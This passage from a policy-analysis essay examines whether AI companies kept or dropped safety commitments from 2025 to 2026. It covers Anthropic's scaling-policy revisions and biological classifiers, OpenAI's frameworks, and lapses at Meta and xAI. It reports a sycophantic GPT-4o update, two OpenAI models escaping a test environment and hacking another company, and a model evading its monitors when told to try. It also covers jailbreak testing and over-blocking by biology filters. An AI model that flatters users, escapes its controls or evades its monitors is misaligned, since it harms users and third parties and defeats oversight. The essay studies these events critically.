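Anthropic's promise was never unconditional, because the competitor clause was there from the start. That doesn't fully answer the complaint, because version 3.0 lets Anthropic be the first to cross a threshold. Mowshowitz notes that the old clause applied when another developer had already crossed one or was about to. The early version, in force when Hubinger made his remark, was narrower still.

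Williams and Freund at first viewed the rewrite negatively but became more positive. They had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and thought it better for the company to admit this than to leave in place a promise it would not honor. They thought that using the old clause would have tempted Anthropic to argue that its models added little risk even when they added a lot. But they feared that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable to the Risk Reports. They also argued that if the problem is collective action, Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation than it had.

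Karnofsky and Mowshowitz also disagree about what made the old policy work. Karnofsky believes that without something like it, Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to biological jailbreaks. The classifiers required work from many teams with other priorities, and the policy made it clear that the company expected them to do it. He thinks this was mostly because everyone at the company knew the goal was public and had the leadership's support, so anything that endangered it met resistance. Mowshowitz doubts that a list of aspirations will have the same effect once the company no longer has to stop if it fails to meet them.

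Some early evidence supports Karnofsky's view. One Roadmap goal was for Anthropic to build an internal method that could find jailbreaks in its chemical and biological classifiers at least as well as all its bug bounty participants combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* report that the company met this goal in October 2026, almost three months early, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run from April to September. However, Anthropic judged the result itself, and the goal did not require it to delay a product.

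### From version 3.0 to version 3.4

Anthropic revised the policy four times in the next five months. In April, it clarified that it remained free to pause whenever it thought this appropriate. Later that month, it strengthened a check on management by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers. In July, it weakened another check, the promise in Version 3.0 to show complete Risk Reports to all staff with regular clearance. The revised policy guarantees this for only 200 employees, and the rest see a version with minimal redactions. Anthropic cited its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

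Anthropic made the most important change for biology on 26 May, when it rewrote the threshold for novel weapons. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, keeps the new wording.

| Part of the threshold | February 2026 | Since May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What the model can do | "Significantly help" someone create or obtain and deploy a weapon | "Functionally substitute for the scarce human expertise" that such work now requires |
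| Who uses it | For example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | A team with, for example, millions of dollars and recent PhDs from top programmes |
| Comparison | None stated | A world with only the best AI models of 2023, where the team would have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists |
| Scale of harm | Far beyond COVID-19 | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |

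The new threshold is stricter about harm, since a weapon no longer has to be far worse than COVID-19 to count. It also gives outsiders a clearer idea of what Anthropic is trying to measure. But a model now has to do more to reach it. A model that halved an expert team's work could reasonably count as giving significant help under the February wording, but fall short of the new threshold if the team still needed a world-leading specialist for one step.

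Anthropic explained only that the revision would "better track the threat model of concern". Whether the revision loosened the rule overall depends on which models would cross one version's threshold but not the other's. A well-funded team with good scientists might be held back mainly by the lack of a rare specialist, in which case the two versions would give similar results.

Less now depends on whether a model crosses the threshold. Before February, crossing the equivalent threshold would have required ASL-4 protections or a pause. Under the current policy, Anthropic would extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of biological work and send policy recommendations to governments. It had already done something similar when it released Claude Fable 5 with restrictions on a much wider range of biological research. Karnofsky had hoped that lower stakes would make the company's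 assessments more honest. The threshold became harder to reach three months later, which does not refute him, but outside reviewers should examine that kind of change.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the new threshold among the changes since the previous report. On 2 December, Anthropic still listed version 3.4 as the current policy.

### Breaking a rule, changing it, and outliving it

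A developer breaks a rule when it violates the version in force at the time. xAI did this in May 2025, when it missed its own three-month deadline for a safety framework. Anthropic committed a minor breach under its first policy when it finished a round of tests three days late. Such breaches are the easiest to prove if the rule is precise and outsiders can see what the company did.

Changing a rule before it takes effect is different from breaking it. Anthropic had not yet declared that any model needed ASL-4 protections when it dropped the promise to pause, so it broke no requirement then in force. Its policy had also always allowed the board to approve amendments. Such a change harms people who made decisions because they expected the rule to last, and how much notice they get matters too. Anthropic dropped the promise to pause before a particular release depended on it and published a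 long explanation, but it narrowed the insider rule only days before launching Claude Opus 4.

A company can also keep a practice after dropping the obligation behind it. Google did this when it kept its CBRN protections on Gemini 3 Pro even though it had concluded that the model had not reached even the alert threshold. Third parties lose nothing as long as the practice continues. But a public promise makes a safeguard more embarrassing to drop. Without one, the company will find it easier to stop when the safeguard becomes expensive, which is when third parties most need the rule.

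On 30 November 2026, nine months after giving up its promise to pause, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). In the essay announcing the pause, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the danger of losing control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required) to hold it back when something looks wrong".

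The announcement counts against the prediction that Anthropic would never accept such a cost once it was free not to. Mowshowitz promised in April to admit he was wrong if the company paused for an extended period at significant cost to itself, but it is too early to say whether this pause will qualify. The pause is also narrower than the old commitment, which covered training as well as release. Version 3.4 did not require the pause, and Anthropic can end it whenever it chooses.

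## Did other protections give way first?

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had stronger biological safeguards at the end of 2025 than at the start. That alone doesn't test the economic prediction, which is about the order in which protections give way. A test needs other protections to compare with the biological ones, and a rule for describing them that does not depend on the result. Four questions apply to each case:

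- **Who bears the harm?** A protection that covers both users and third parties counts for whichever group it mainly protects.
- **What does it cost the developer in money, time and lost usage?**
- **Can outsiders see whether it works?**
- **What happened, and when?** A protection that the developer never offered can't count as eroded, however badly people needed it.

The cases exclude the shortened tests and missing system cards at OpenAI and Google, because safety testing protects both users and third parties.

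### Protections for users

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update that led the model to flatter ChatGPT users and agree with them far too readily. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, already discouraged flattery.

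OpenAI traced the problem partly to training, in which it scores a model's answers and makes high-scoring ones more likely. For this update, it added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes the update's changes together weakened the influence of the main score, which had limited flattery.

Before the launch, some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the model was slightly off. But the company's launch review did not test for flattery, and users in a small trial liked the new version. OpenAI sided with the trial users, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April it could see the problem, and the next day it began restoring the old version. It then promised to test for flattery and to block a launch over such behaviour even if users liked the model.

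The trial users rewarded OpenAI for weakening a protection meant to benefit them, whereas the economic argument assumes that customers punish a company that harms them. A company can lose many sales by keeping a user protection if people enjoy what it prevents, so the lost-sales term *s* in the keep-or-drop condition can be large.

The dispute over OpenAI's self-harm rules is far more serious. Matthew and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son Adam, who had talked to ChatGPT about suicide for months before he died on 11 April. In October they amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had deliberately relaxed its rules. Ostrovsky (2025), in *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims*, describes three versions:

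1. In July 2022, OpenAI's guidelines told the model to refuse conversations about self-harm.
2. In May 2024, shortly before GPT-4o's release, OpenAI told it not to "change or quit the conversation", but also not to encourage or enable self-harm.
3. In February 2025, OpenAI introduced a list of disallowed content that did not include self-harm, though it kept the ban on encouraging it elsewhere in the document.

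*News Alert* (2025), a summary of the amended complaint from the family's side, overstates the February change by describing it as a downgrade of the ban to an instruction to take care in risky situations. OpenAI (2025) still wrote that the model "must not encourage or enable self-harm", gave a request for suicide methods as an example of what to refuse, and gave this rule more authority than its advice on mental health conversations. That advice included never quitting the conversation, and Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, fairly points out that the two instructions can conflict. The change also had a humane reason, since a flat refusal may leave a desperate person with nobody to talk to.

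The family's side also cites Adam's growing use of ChatGPT. He went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. These figures are consistent with the allegation, but also with a worsening crisis that the February change did not cause.

According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the lawyers' original complaint alleged that Sam Altman had moved up GPT-4o's launch to compete with Google, and that this made proper safety testing impossible. Edelson, one of the lawyers, told TIME that OpenAI had done a week of testing instead of months.

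OpenAI replied in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint had quoted selectively from the chats. In its court filing, it argued that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and had not caused his death, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025). It also cited his account of having suicidal thoughts for several years before he used the chatbot. A California court combined several similar cases in early 2026, and in October the legal group Tech Justice Law filed three more suits.

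OpenAI replaced a firm refusal rule with a looser one in 2024. That change counts as erosion, although its motive and effect are disputed. The company later added protections, including parental controls in September 2025 (OpenAI, *An update on our mental health-related work*, 2026) and special rules for users under 18.

Meta's rules for its chatbots are harder to defend. In August 2025 Reuters obtained an internal Meta document that allowed the chatbots to hold romantic or sensual conversations with children. Dawn's *Meta’s AI rules have let bots hold sensual chats with kids* (2025), which carries the Reuters story, reports that Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document. Meta removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman said they were erroneous and that company policy prohibited such content, but admitted that Meta had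 enforced the policy inconsistently. Senator Josh Hawley objected that Meta had retracted the passages only after they became public (*Hawley Letter to Meta re AI Chatbots Engaging Romantically with Kids*, 2025).

Some Meta staff had raised concerns much earlier. DZRH News' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), also a Reuters story, describes internal messages that New Mexico's attorney general obtained for a lawsuit. In March 2024 one employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard for parental controls" but that the AI group's leaders had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg. Nick Clegg, then Meta's head of global policy, worried that sexual interactions might become teenagers' main use of the chatbots. The filing contains no messages written by Zuckerberg. Meta accused the state of cherry-picking and said the same documents show that he wanted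 to keep explicit chatbots away from younger users.

Meta announced interim limits for teenagers in August 2025, when a spokesperson admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate, according to The Decoder (2025). In January 2026 it suspended teenagers' access to its AI companions until it had a new version. Teenagers who used these chatbots were poorly placed to judge the danger, and their parents could not see the guidelines, so Meta faced little market pressure until someone leaked them.

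### Protections for third parties

On 15 April 2025, nine days before the update that made ChatGPT flatter users, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its Preparedness Framework. Under the earlier version, the company could not release a model whose ability to change people's beliefs still rated High after safeguards. OpenAI said it would now address the risk through its Model Spec, limits on using its tools for political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into influence operations.

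OpenAI's reason was that the framework now covered only risks that met five criteria. The harm had to be severe, which OpenAI defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It also had to be either immediate or impossible to remedy. These criteria are sensible for a policy about catastrophes, but they exclude gradual, diffuse harm, which companies already have the least incentive to prevent. Under the framework, no score on a persuasion test can now block a release. There is no sign that persuasion tests had been delaying products, so the protection OpenAI publicly narrowed was probably easy to keep.

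OpenAI's video app Sora 2 reached a million downloads in less than five days in autumn 2025, according to *Sora 2 and the Deepfake Dilemma* (2025). *Forgiveness Before Permission* notes that OpenAI had listed the misuse of people's likenesses among the risks in its system card. Users still made fake videos of the actor Bryan Cranston without his permission.

OpenAI expressed regret and strengthened its filters. *OpenAI promises stronger protection on Sora 2 after Bryan Cranston complains* (Combs, 2025) quotes a statement from the actors' union that OpenAI had required people to opt in "from the start". If so, the company had failed to enforce its own rule. MPR News (2025) instead described the opt-in policy as one OpenAI announced after the union and talent agencies raised concerns.

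Dead people had less protection than living people. OpenAI paused videos of Martin Luther King Jr. in mid-October after his daughter complained about them (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *OpenAI pauses AI-generated deepfakes of Martin Luther King Jr. on Sora 2*), but continued to allow videos of other dead celebrities. Cranston and the King family were third parties who could identify the harm, name the company responsible and attract attention, none of which the future victims of a biological weapon can do.

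xAI had a worse failure a few months later. Around the end of December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and it publicly posted sexualised images of women and, in some cases, children. xAI's acceptable use policy already banned pornographic depictions of real people. The company first limited image generation on X to paying subscribers, and in mid-January X announced that it would block edits showing real people in revealing clothes.

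xAI kept its biological filters, which also protect third parties. Many more customers want to edit pictures than ask about pathogens, however, so strict image rules probably cost xAI more.

### The missing safeguards for GPT-5.3-Codex

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model it hoped would help it reclaim the lead in AI coding (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). It was the first model OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. For such models, the framework called for safeguards against misalignment before large-scale use inside the company. These were meant to protect OpenAI from sabotage by its own model, and to protect third parties if the model escaped its controls.

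The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing the model without these safeguards. It argued that OpenAI had therefore violated SB 53, a California law in force since January, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Gallagher gives the maximum penalty as $1 million per violation, which is tiny for a company then valued at $730 billion.

OpenAI replied that its wording had been "ambiguous". It said it had meant to require the safeguards only when a model had High cyber capability "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. The phrase appears in the framework's description of the risk, but OpenAI attached no such condition to the safeguards listed beside it. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, did not think the wording was ambiguous.

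OpenAI's reading has some support, because the safeguards respond to a danger that OpenAI had described as depending on autonomy. But the framework also lists "Lack of Autonomous Capability" as a claim the company might make in a Safeguards Report, which suggests that OpenAI should have made that argument in a report instead of treating it as a reason not to write one.

The evidence about autonomy was also thin. OpenAI admitted in its *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) that it had no robust test for long-range autonomy and relied on substitutes. It monitored employees' use of the model only after the fact, which it acknowledged would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report on internal use. US government testers found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cyber tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI rated the model High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level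 out, but it did not apply the same caution to autonomy.

OpenAI kept its full biological safeguards on the same model. It was more lenient about cyberattacks, which also harm third parties:

- **Jailbreaks.** Testers spent 1,375 hours attacking the main cyber filter and found six universal jailbreaks. OpenAI decided that these should not block the launch and planned to fix them later. With ChatGPT agent, it had fixed the biological ones before launch.
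- **Access.** Logged-in users could use the model's advanced cyber abilities by default, subject to monitoring, and had to verify their identity only if they used the riskier ones often. The agent had launched with detailed dual-use biology blocked for everyone.

OpenAI likely made its cyber filter less strict than its biological one because an equally strict filter would have frustrated the customers it was trying to win. Programmers have many legitimate uses for cybersecurity help, and the cyber filter often wrongly flags these as attacks. On a deliberately difficult set of examples, only 24% of the answers it flagged were high-risk.

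In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and hacked another company, and critics again questioned its safeguards against misalignment (Nolan (2026), in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). OpenAI did much more to guard against misalignment in its next major model, GPT-6 Astra, in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), the company monitors for misalignment whenever the model uses tools for outside customers, "with significant compute cost". It also monitors all use inside the company, and the model had to pass an alignment evaluation before employees could use it. OpenAI found that Astra could sometimes evade the monitors when told to try. Still, OpenAI added an expensive safeguard that customers can hardly see, while competition was at least as intense as before.

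### The predicted order and the actual one

| Protection | Who bears the harm | Cost to the developer | Visible to outsiders | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, self-harm rules | Users | Possibly high: less usage | Rules public, enforcement hidden | Loosened in May 2024, disputed change in February 2025, new protections from September 2025 |
| Meta, chatbot rules for minors | Users | Probably high: less usage by teenagers | Rules hidden | Chatbots released in early 2024, rules tightened after a leak in August 2025 |
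| OpenAI, persuasion threshold | Mostly third parties | Probably low | Yes | Removed in April 2025 |
| OpenAI, limits on flattery | Users | High in the short run: users liked it | Yes | Failed in April 2025, restored within days |
| OpenAI, consent for Sora videos | Third parties | Probably high: less appeal | Yes | Weak at launch in autumn 2025, strengthened within weeks |
| xAI, limits on Grok's images | Third parties | Probably high: less appeal | Yes | Failed in December 2025, tightened in January 2026 |
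| OpenAI, misalignment safeguards | OpenAI and third parties | High: computing and delay | Mostly hidden | Disputed gap in February 2026, broad monitoring by September |
| OpenAI, biological filters | Third parties | Probably low | Partly | Expanded in July 2025, kept in February 2026 |

The prediction that third parties lose their protections first fits the evidence poorly. The earliest changes in the table affected users, and in 2025 OpenAI allowed its limits on flattery to weaken while it was building stronger biological filters. The removal of persuasion fits the prediction better, but it came only nine days before the flattering update, so the order of those two changes isn't evidence for the prediction.

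OpenAI's responses to flattery and to Sora make a fairer comparison, because both protections came from the same company, were visible, and probably reduced the product's appeal. OpenAI withdrew the flattering version of GPT-4o within days, but it took weeks to strengthen the protections for people in Sora's videos, and these still didn't cover most dead celebrities. This modestly supports the idea that users come first. But restoring an older version of GPT-4o was also easier than improving Sora's filters.

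Cost explains more of the pattern in the table. Six of the seven protections that slipped would probably have reduced usage, used computing power or delayed a product, and persuasion is the only clear exception. The biological filters were cheap and survived. But nobody has published what most of these protections cost in lost sales, so the entries in the cost column are judgements by someone who already knew which protections had slipped. A sceptic could also argue that Meta neglected to protect minors even though doing so was cheap for a company of its size.

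Protections failed even where people could see the effects, but those failures seem to have ended sooner. OpenAI and xAI responded within days or weeks to public complaints about flattery and fake images. Meta changed its hidden rules only after they leaked, more than a year after its staff had raised concerns about the chatbots. The gap in OpenAI's misalignment safeguards lasted for months even though the company had disclosed it, perhaps because customers did not notice any difference.

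These patterns rest on seven cases, nearly all of which are here because they made news. Protections that held without incident would not have made news, and neither would lapses that nobody discovered, though those lapses would best support the prediction about hidden protections. The biological safeguards were included whether or not they had failed, so comparing them with a list of failures makes them look better than they should. A list of biological failures would include xAI's launch of Grok 4, which got its filters only days later.

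Rivalry is also clearly connected to only a few of the cases. The Raine family's lawyers allege that OpenAI shortened GPT-4o's testing because it feared Google, and OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex while trying to regain a lead. But OpenAI traced the flattery mainly to its training methods, and according to a summary of a 2024 meeting at Meta, Zuckerberg preferred looser rules for reasons of "choice and non-censorship". A company with no rivals could have made several of the same decisions, because it would also earn more from people who used its chatbot more often.

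## Why did the biological safeguards survive?

The simplest explanation is that the biological filters were cheap. The best figures, from Anthropic, show their cost falling steeply over about a year, but they were still more expensive when Anthropic first had to decide whether to use them.

### What the filters cost

Anthropic's prototype classifiers withstood more than 3,000 hours of attacks by invited testers. But Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says the prototypes refused too many harmless requests and used a lot of computing power, so they might not have been practical to deploy. An improved version still increased the computing power needed to run the model by almost a quarter. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the extra computing and the refusals "limited the deployment viability" of that version too.

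| Anthropic's classifiers | Extra computing | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Prototype | High, no figure given | High, no figure given |
| Improved research version, February 2025 | 23.7% | 0.38% |
| Version released with Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Not published | Perhaps 0.08% |
| Constitutional Classifiers++, January 2026 | About 1% | 0.05% |

The May figure is an estimate. In its announcement of Claude Sonnet 4.5, quoted by CyberScoop, Anthropic said it had cut false alarms tenfold since first describing the classifiers and by half since Opus 4. If the initial rate was 0.38%, the classifiers on Opus 4 wrongly refused about one in 1,300 harmless requests.

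Anthropic designed the smaller classifiers it put on Opus 4 to raise fewer false alarms, which could have made them miss more attacks. Instead, they blocked 98.3% of attacks collected during an earlier bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the research system.

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* explains that the later savings came from checking conversations in two stages. A probe screens every exchange with very little extra compute, because it uses numbers the model already computes as it writes. Only suspicious exchanges go to a larger classifier, which reads the question and answer together. OpenAI had already put a fast filter in front of a slower one for ChatGPT agent. Testers spent 1,700 hours attacking Anthropic's two-stage system and found one serious weakness but no universal jailbreak.

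For a company that spends $1 billion a year running its models, the February 2025 version of Anthropic's classifiers would cost about $237 million a year and the January 2026 version about $10 million. An extra $237 million could matter in a price war, but $10 million would be easy to absorb. Low cost is therefore a better explanation for why Anthropic kept its classifiers than for why it introduced them in May 2025.

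The averages also don't show which users were most affected. When Anthropic tested a way of retraining its classifiers against new jailbreaks, the false-alarm rate on a set of advanced biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%. A biologist could find such a filter very frustrating, but most paying customers would never notice it.

Anthropic later called the overall cost of ASL-3 reasonable, but that cost partly reflects how much protection Anthropic decided to require. The company interprets its own standard, and in its May 2025 safeguards report it rejected any reading that would require "extraordinarily restrictive measures" with costs out of proportion to their benefits.

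### The broader filters on Claude Fable 5

Anthropic gave up much more in June 2026, when it released Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. Fable 5 was the public version of Mythos 5, a model that Anthropic otherwise offered only to selected organisations.

The evidence of danger was stronger with Mythos 5 than it had been in 2025. Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* describes an exercise in which pairs of biologists planned a difficult project with the model. Two of the three teams of generalists did better than all three teams of specialists. The teams finished in 16 hours, and expert graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

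When a classifier flagged a question, the system passed it to a less capable model, at first Claude Opus 4.8 and later Opus 5. Mowshowitz estimated that "something like 5%" of ordinary queries triggered a filter. That is about 100 times the rate at which Constitutional Classifiers++ refused harmless requests, but his figure is rough and also covers the filters for cyberattacks and AI development.

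Users complained at once. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reports a backlash from AI researchers over the rerouted questions. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, reports that some users' sessions had stopped midway over harmless requests. The angriest reaction was to a different safeguard, which would have secretly made Fable 5 worse at helping people develop competing AI models. Anthropic agreed within 48 hours to make that safeguard visible, and said it was also adjusting its biological filters to trigger less often on harmless requests.

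Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology safeguards on 7 August. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the change cut biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Fable 5 now usually answers questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology. Anthropic still blocks questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remains unsuitable for professional biology research.

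Constantin calls this a loosening, and Anthropic does block less than it did in June. It counts as erosion if the filter now misses more dangerous requests. A developer can reduce false alarms without putting third parties at greater risk by making a classifier better at telling harmless questions from dangerous ones. It can also reduce them by raising the level of risk at which the classifier triggers, but that lets more dangerous requests through.

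Anthropic seems to have both refined its classifier and loosened it. It rewrote the classifier's rules to describe harmless uses in detail, and it blocked fewer of the very likely harmless questions that it had been blocking as a safety margin. It checked that the new version would still "generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research, but it didn't publish a figure for how many dangerous requests get past. FAR.AI's unsuccessful search for a universal jailbreak took place in July, before this change, so it tested the older filters.

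Better targeting is the more likely explanation for the narrower filters. Blocking a question about a blood test protects nobody, and even the narrower filters cover far more biology than the ones Anthropic used in 2025. Anthropic had also presented the broad version as a starting point. But the announcement omits the figure that matters to third parties, so a company that wanted to hide a real loss of protection could have published the same announcement.

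The June filters may also have lost Anthropic fewer sales than the complaints suggest. Users whose questions triggered a filter still got an answer from a capable model. Mowshowitz considered Fable 5 the best model available to the public, so customers who left would often have had to use a worse one. Anthropic also said that without the broad filter, it would have held the model back for weeks or months while it improved the classifiers. Refusals therefore probably lost Anthropic fewer sales than a delay would have.

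Anthropic is also trying to win back the lost customers without opening the model to everyone. Its verification programme gives life scientists less restrictive safeguards, and *Claude Mythos 5.2* advertises the company's most capable biology model to vetted organisations.

### Most of the law came later

Legal pressure is another possible reason the safeguards survived, but it is a weak explanation for the decisions of May and July 2025, given the dates.

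| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic activates ASL-3 for Claude Opus 4 |
| June 2025 | New York's legislature passes the RAISE Act |
| 10 July 2025 | The European Commission publishes its code of practice for general-purpose AI |
| 17 July 2025 | OpenAI launches ChatGPT agent with its High safeguards |
| 2 August 2025 | The EU obligations that the code explains begin to apply |
| September 2025 | California's governor signs SB 53 |
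| 1 January 2026 | SB 53 takes effect |
| 27 March 2026 | New York's governor signs the final version of the RAISE Act |
| 1 January 2027 | The RAISE Act takes effect |

The European code is the best candidate explanation. It asks developers to assess and reduce severe risks, and companies had known such duties were coming since the EU passed its AI Act in 2024. OpenAI launched ChatGPT agent a week after the code appeared, but it had set its High standard in April, and Anthropic had described its classifiers in February. Both companies may have had the coming rules in mind, though neither needed them to start work on safeguards.

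The law is a more plausible explanation in xAI's case. At the end of July, xAI agreed to the code's chapter on safety and security, and three weeks later it published its finished framework and Grok 4's safety results. Meta refused to sign the code.

The RAISE Act, like SB 53, makes large developers follow a published safety framework, but neither law prescribes particular filters. When Anthropic endorsed SB 53, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and other companies already followed. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the think tank CSIS, found that across American states the most demanding bills failed, while the ones that resembled existing industry practice became law. So the companies' practices shaped these laws more than the reverse.

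The laws could still make it harder to abandon a safeguard later, but their enforcement is weak. New York cut its maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, the same as California's limit, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that California has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Legislators considered requiring outside audits in both laws but dropped the idea. Illinois has since approved a bill that requires them, according to CSIS.

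### Anthropic's second rulebook

SB 53 also left developers free to decide which of their promises would become legally binding. Anthropic could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy, but on 19 December 2025 it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reports that it was the first major AI company to publish a plan for complying with the law. Anthropic said the new document would be its framework under SB 53 and other regulations, while the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond what the law required.

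Gallagher objects that the compliance document is much thinner than the voluntary policy, which contains the detailed promises but which California cannot enforce. The compliance document defines levels of risk but attaches no binding protections to them, so an auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied with it. Anthropic had praised SB 53 for ensuring that companies could not quietly abandon their commitments "as competition intensifies". Two months later it openly dropped its promise to pause, which the law did not prevent because the promise was in the voluntary policy.

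There is a reasonable case for keeping a voluntary policy separate from the legal document, because a company that might be fined for breaking any promise will make fewer of them, while a voluntary policy lets it set more ambitious goals. The legal document is broader in one respect, because it covers radiological and nuclear threats, which Anthropic removed from its voluntary policy in February 2026. But Anthropic's clearest commitment to maintain its biological classifiers is in the voluntary policy, so SB 53 does little to explain why it kept them.

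### Fear, conviction and government testers

A biological attack traced to a chatbot could ruin the company that made it. Bankruptcy limits what a company can lose, but the prospect of losing everything is still a strong reason to pay for a filter. The risk is greater for a company that runs its own chatbot, because its records might show the exact answers the attacker received. The developer of an open-weight model has no such records, which could be one reason Meta and DeepSeek did less.

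This explanation fits xAI poorly. A biological attack could have ruined xAI as easily as OpenAI, yet xAI released Grok 4 before adding even simple biological filters. Fear of ruin explains the difference only if xAI's leaders considered an attack less likely than OpenAI's leaders did, or gave the risk less thought before the launch.

Differences in conviction fit the record better. Many people at Anthropic believed in the danger before they had clear evidence of it, and the company's policy made acting on that belief a condition for launching a model. Anthropic calls this an "internal forcing function", and Karnofsky's account supports the description, since he recounts how the policy got many busy teams to work on the classifiers. Conviction also helps to explain why Anthropic introduced classifiers before it had made them cheap. But it doesn't explain everything, because OpenAI employed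 people who were just as worried and still rated o3 below High in April 2025.

Government testers probably made some safeguards stronger. The UK institute, for example, attacked an early version of Anthropic's classifiers. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI when it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, according to CSIS. Anthropic and OpenAI were also the two companies whose models FAR.AI failed to break that July. Testing may have made their safeguards stronger, or careful companies may have been quicker to invite testers.

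These testers could not block a release in 2025, and their involvement is still inconsistent. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* notes that Anthropic disclosed no independent assessment of that model's chemical and biological risks, although it gave outsiders a near-final version to assess for several other risks.

### Did the companies copy one another?

Anthropic, like Karnofsky, hoped that its policy would start a "race to the top". In February 2026, it said that this had partly succeeded. It said that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks "within a few months" of its own, and that "some companies", which it did not name, had introduced classifiers like those it used for ASL-3.

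The dates give mixed support to the claim that OpenAI and Google imitated Anthropic. OpenAI's first framework came three months after Anthropic's, but Google DeepMind's came eight months after. Anthropic described its classifier method in February 2025 and first used it on a major release in May. OpenAI may have learned from that research, but it put a biological monitor on o3 a month earlier, in April. OpenAI and Google added fuller filters in July and August, which is consistent with imitation, but also with all three companies' models becoming worrying at about the same time.

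The events at xAI are better evidence of pressure from rivals. xAI added its first simple filters within days of launching Grok 4, around the time researchers at rival companies were criticising the release. It did not say why, and it may have planned to add them all along. But other companies had by then made such protections normal, so it was embarrassing for xAI to lack them.

That kind of pressure seems to make developers add a filter more reliably than it makes them build a good one, because outsiders notice a missing filter more easily than a weak one. A year after Grok 4's launch, FAR.AI could still break the safeguards on xAI's newest model for $58.

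Anthropic has written a version of the race to the top into its rules. Williams and Freund report that under version 3.0, the company must make a significant effort to match a competitor's protections if it has strong evidence that they work better and it can adopt them at a similar cost. This is roughly the reverse of a competitor clause. Because of the cost condition, the rule will work best for cheap protections, which companies are also least likely to drop.

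### Was keeping the promise ever expensive in 2025?

Low cost is enough to explain why both Anthropic and xAI keep a filter once it works. It doesn't explain why xAI started late. If xAI could add a keyword filter within a week of launching Grok 4, cost would not have stopped it from having one at launch.

Open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and Meta would have had to give up much more than closed developers to maintain safeguards. They could not enforce a filter after releasing a model's weights, so dependable protection against a dangerous model would have meant withholding the weights.

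Keeping the filters probably never put companies that ran their own models at much of a competitive disadvantage in 2025. There is no public evidence that biological filters drove away many customers, and no public case of a company holding back a finished model because its filters were not ready. A company that cared very little about harm to strangers would still keep a filter that barely hurt its business, so the filters' survival is weak evidence of how much these companies care.

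OpenAI's decision about o3 came closest to testing whether a developer would keep its safeguards at a large commercial cost. If the High safeguards could not have been ready before July, a High rating in April would have meant holding back the company's best reasoning model for up to three months, just after Google had released Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI rated o3 below High, so it did not have to choose between delaying the model and breaking its promise.
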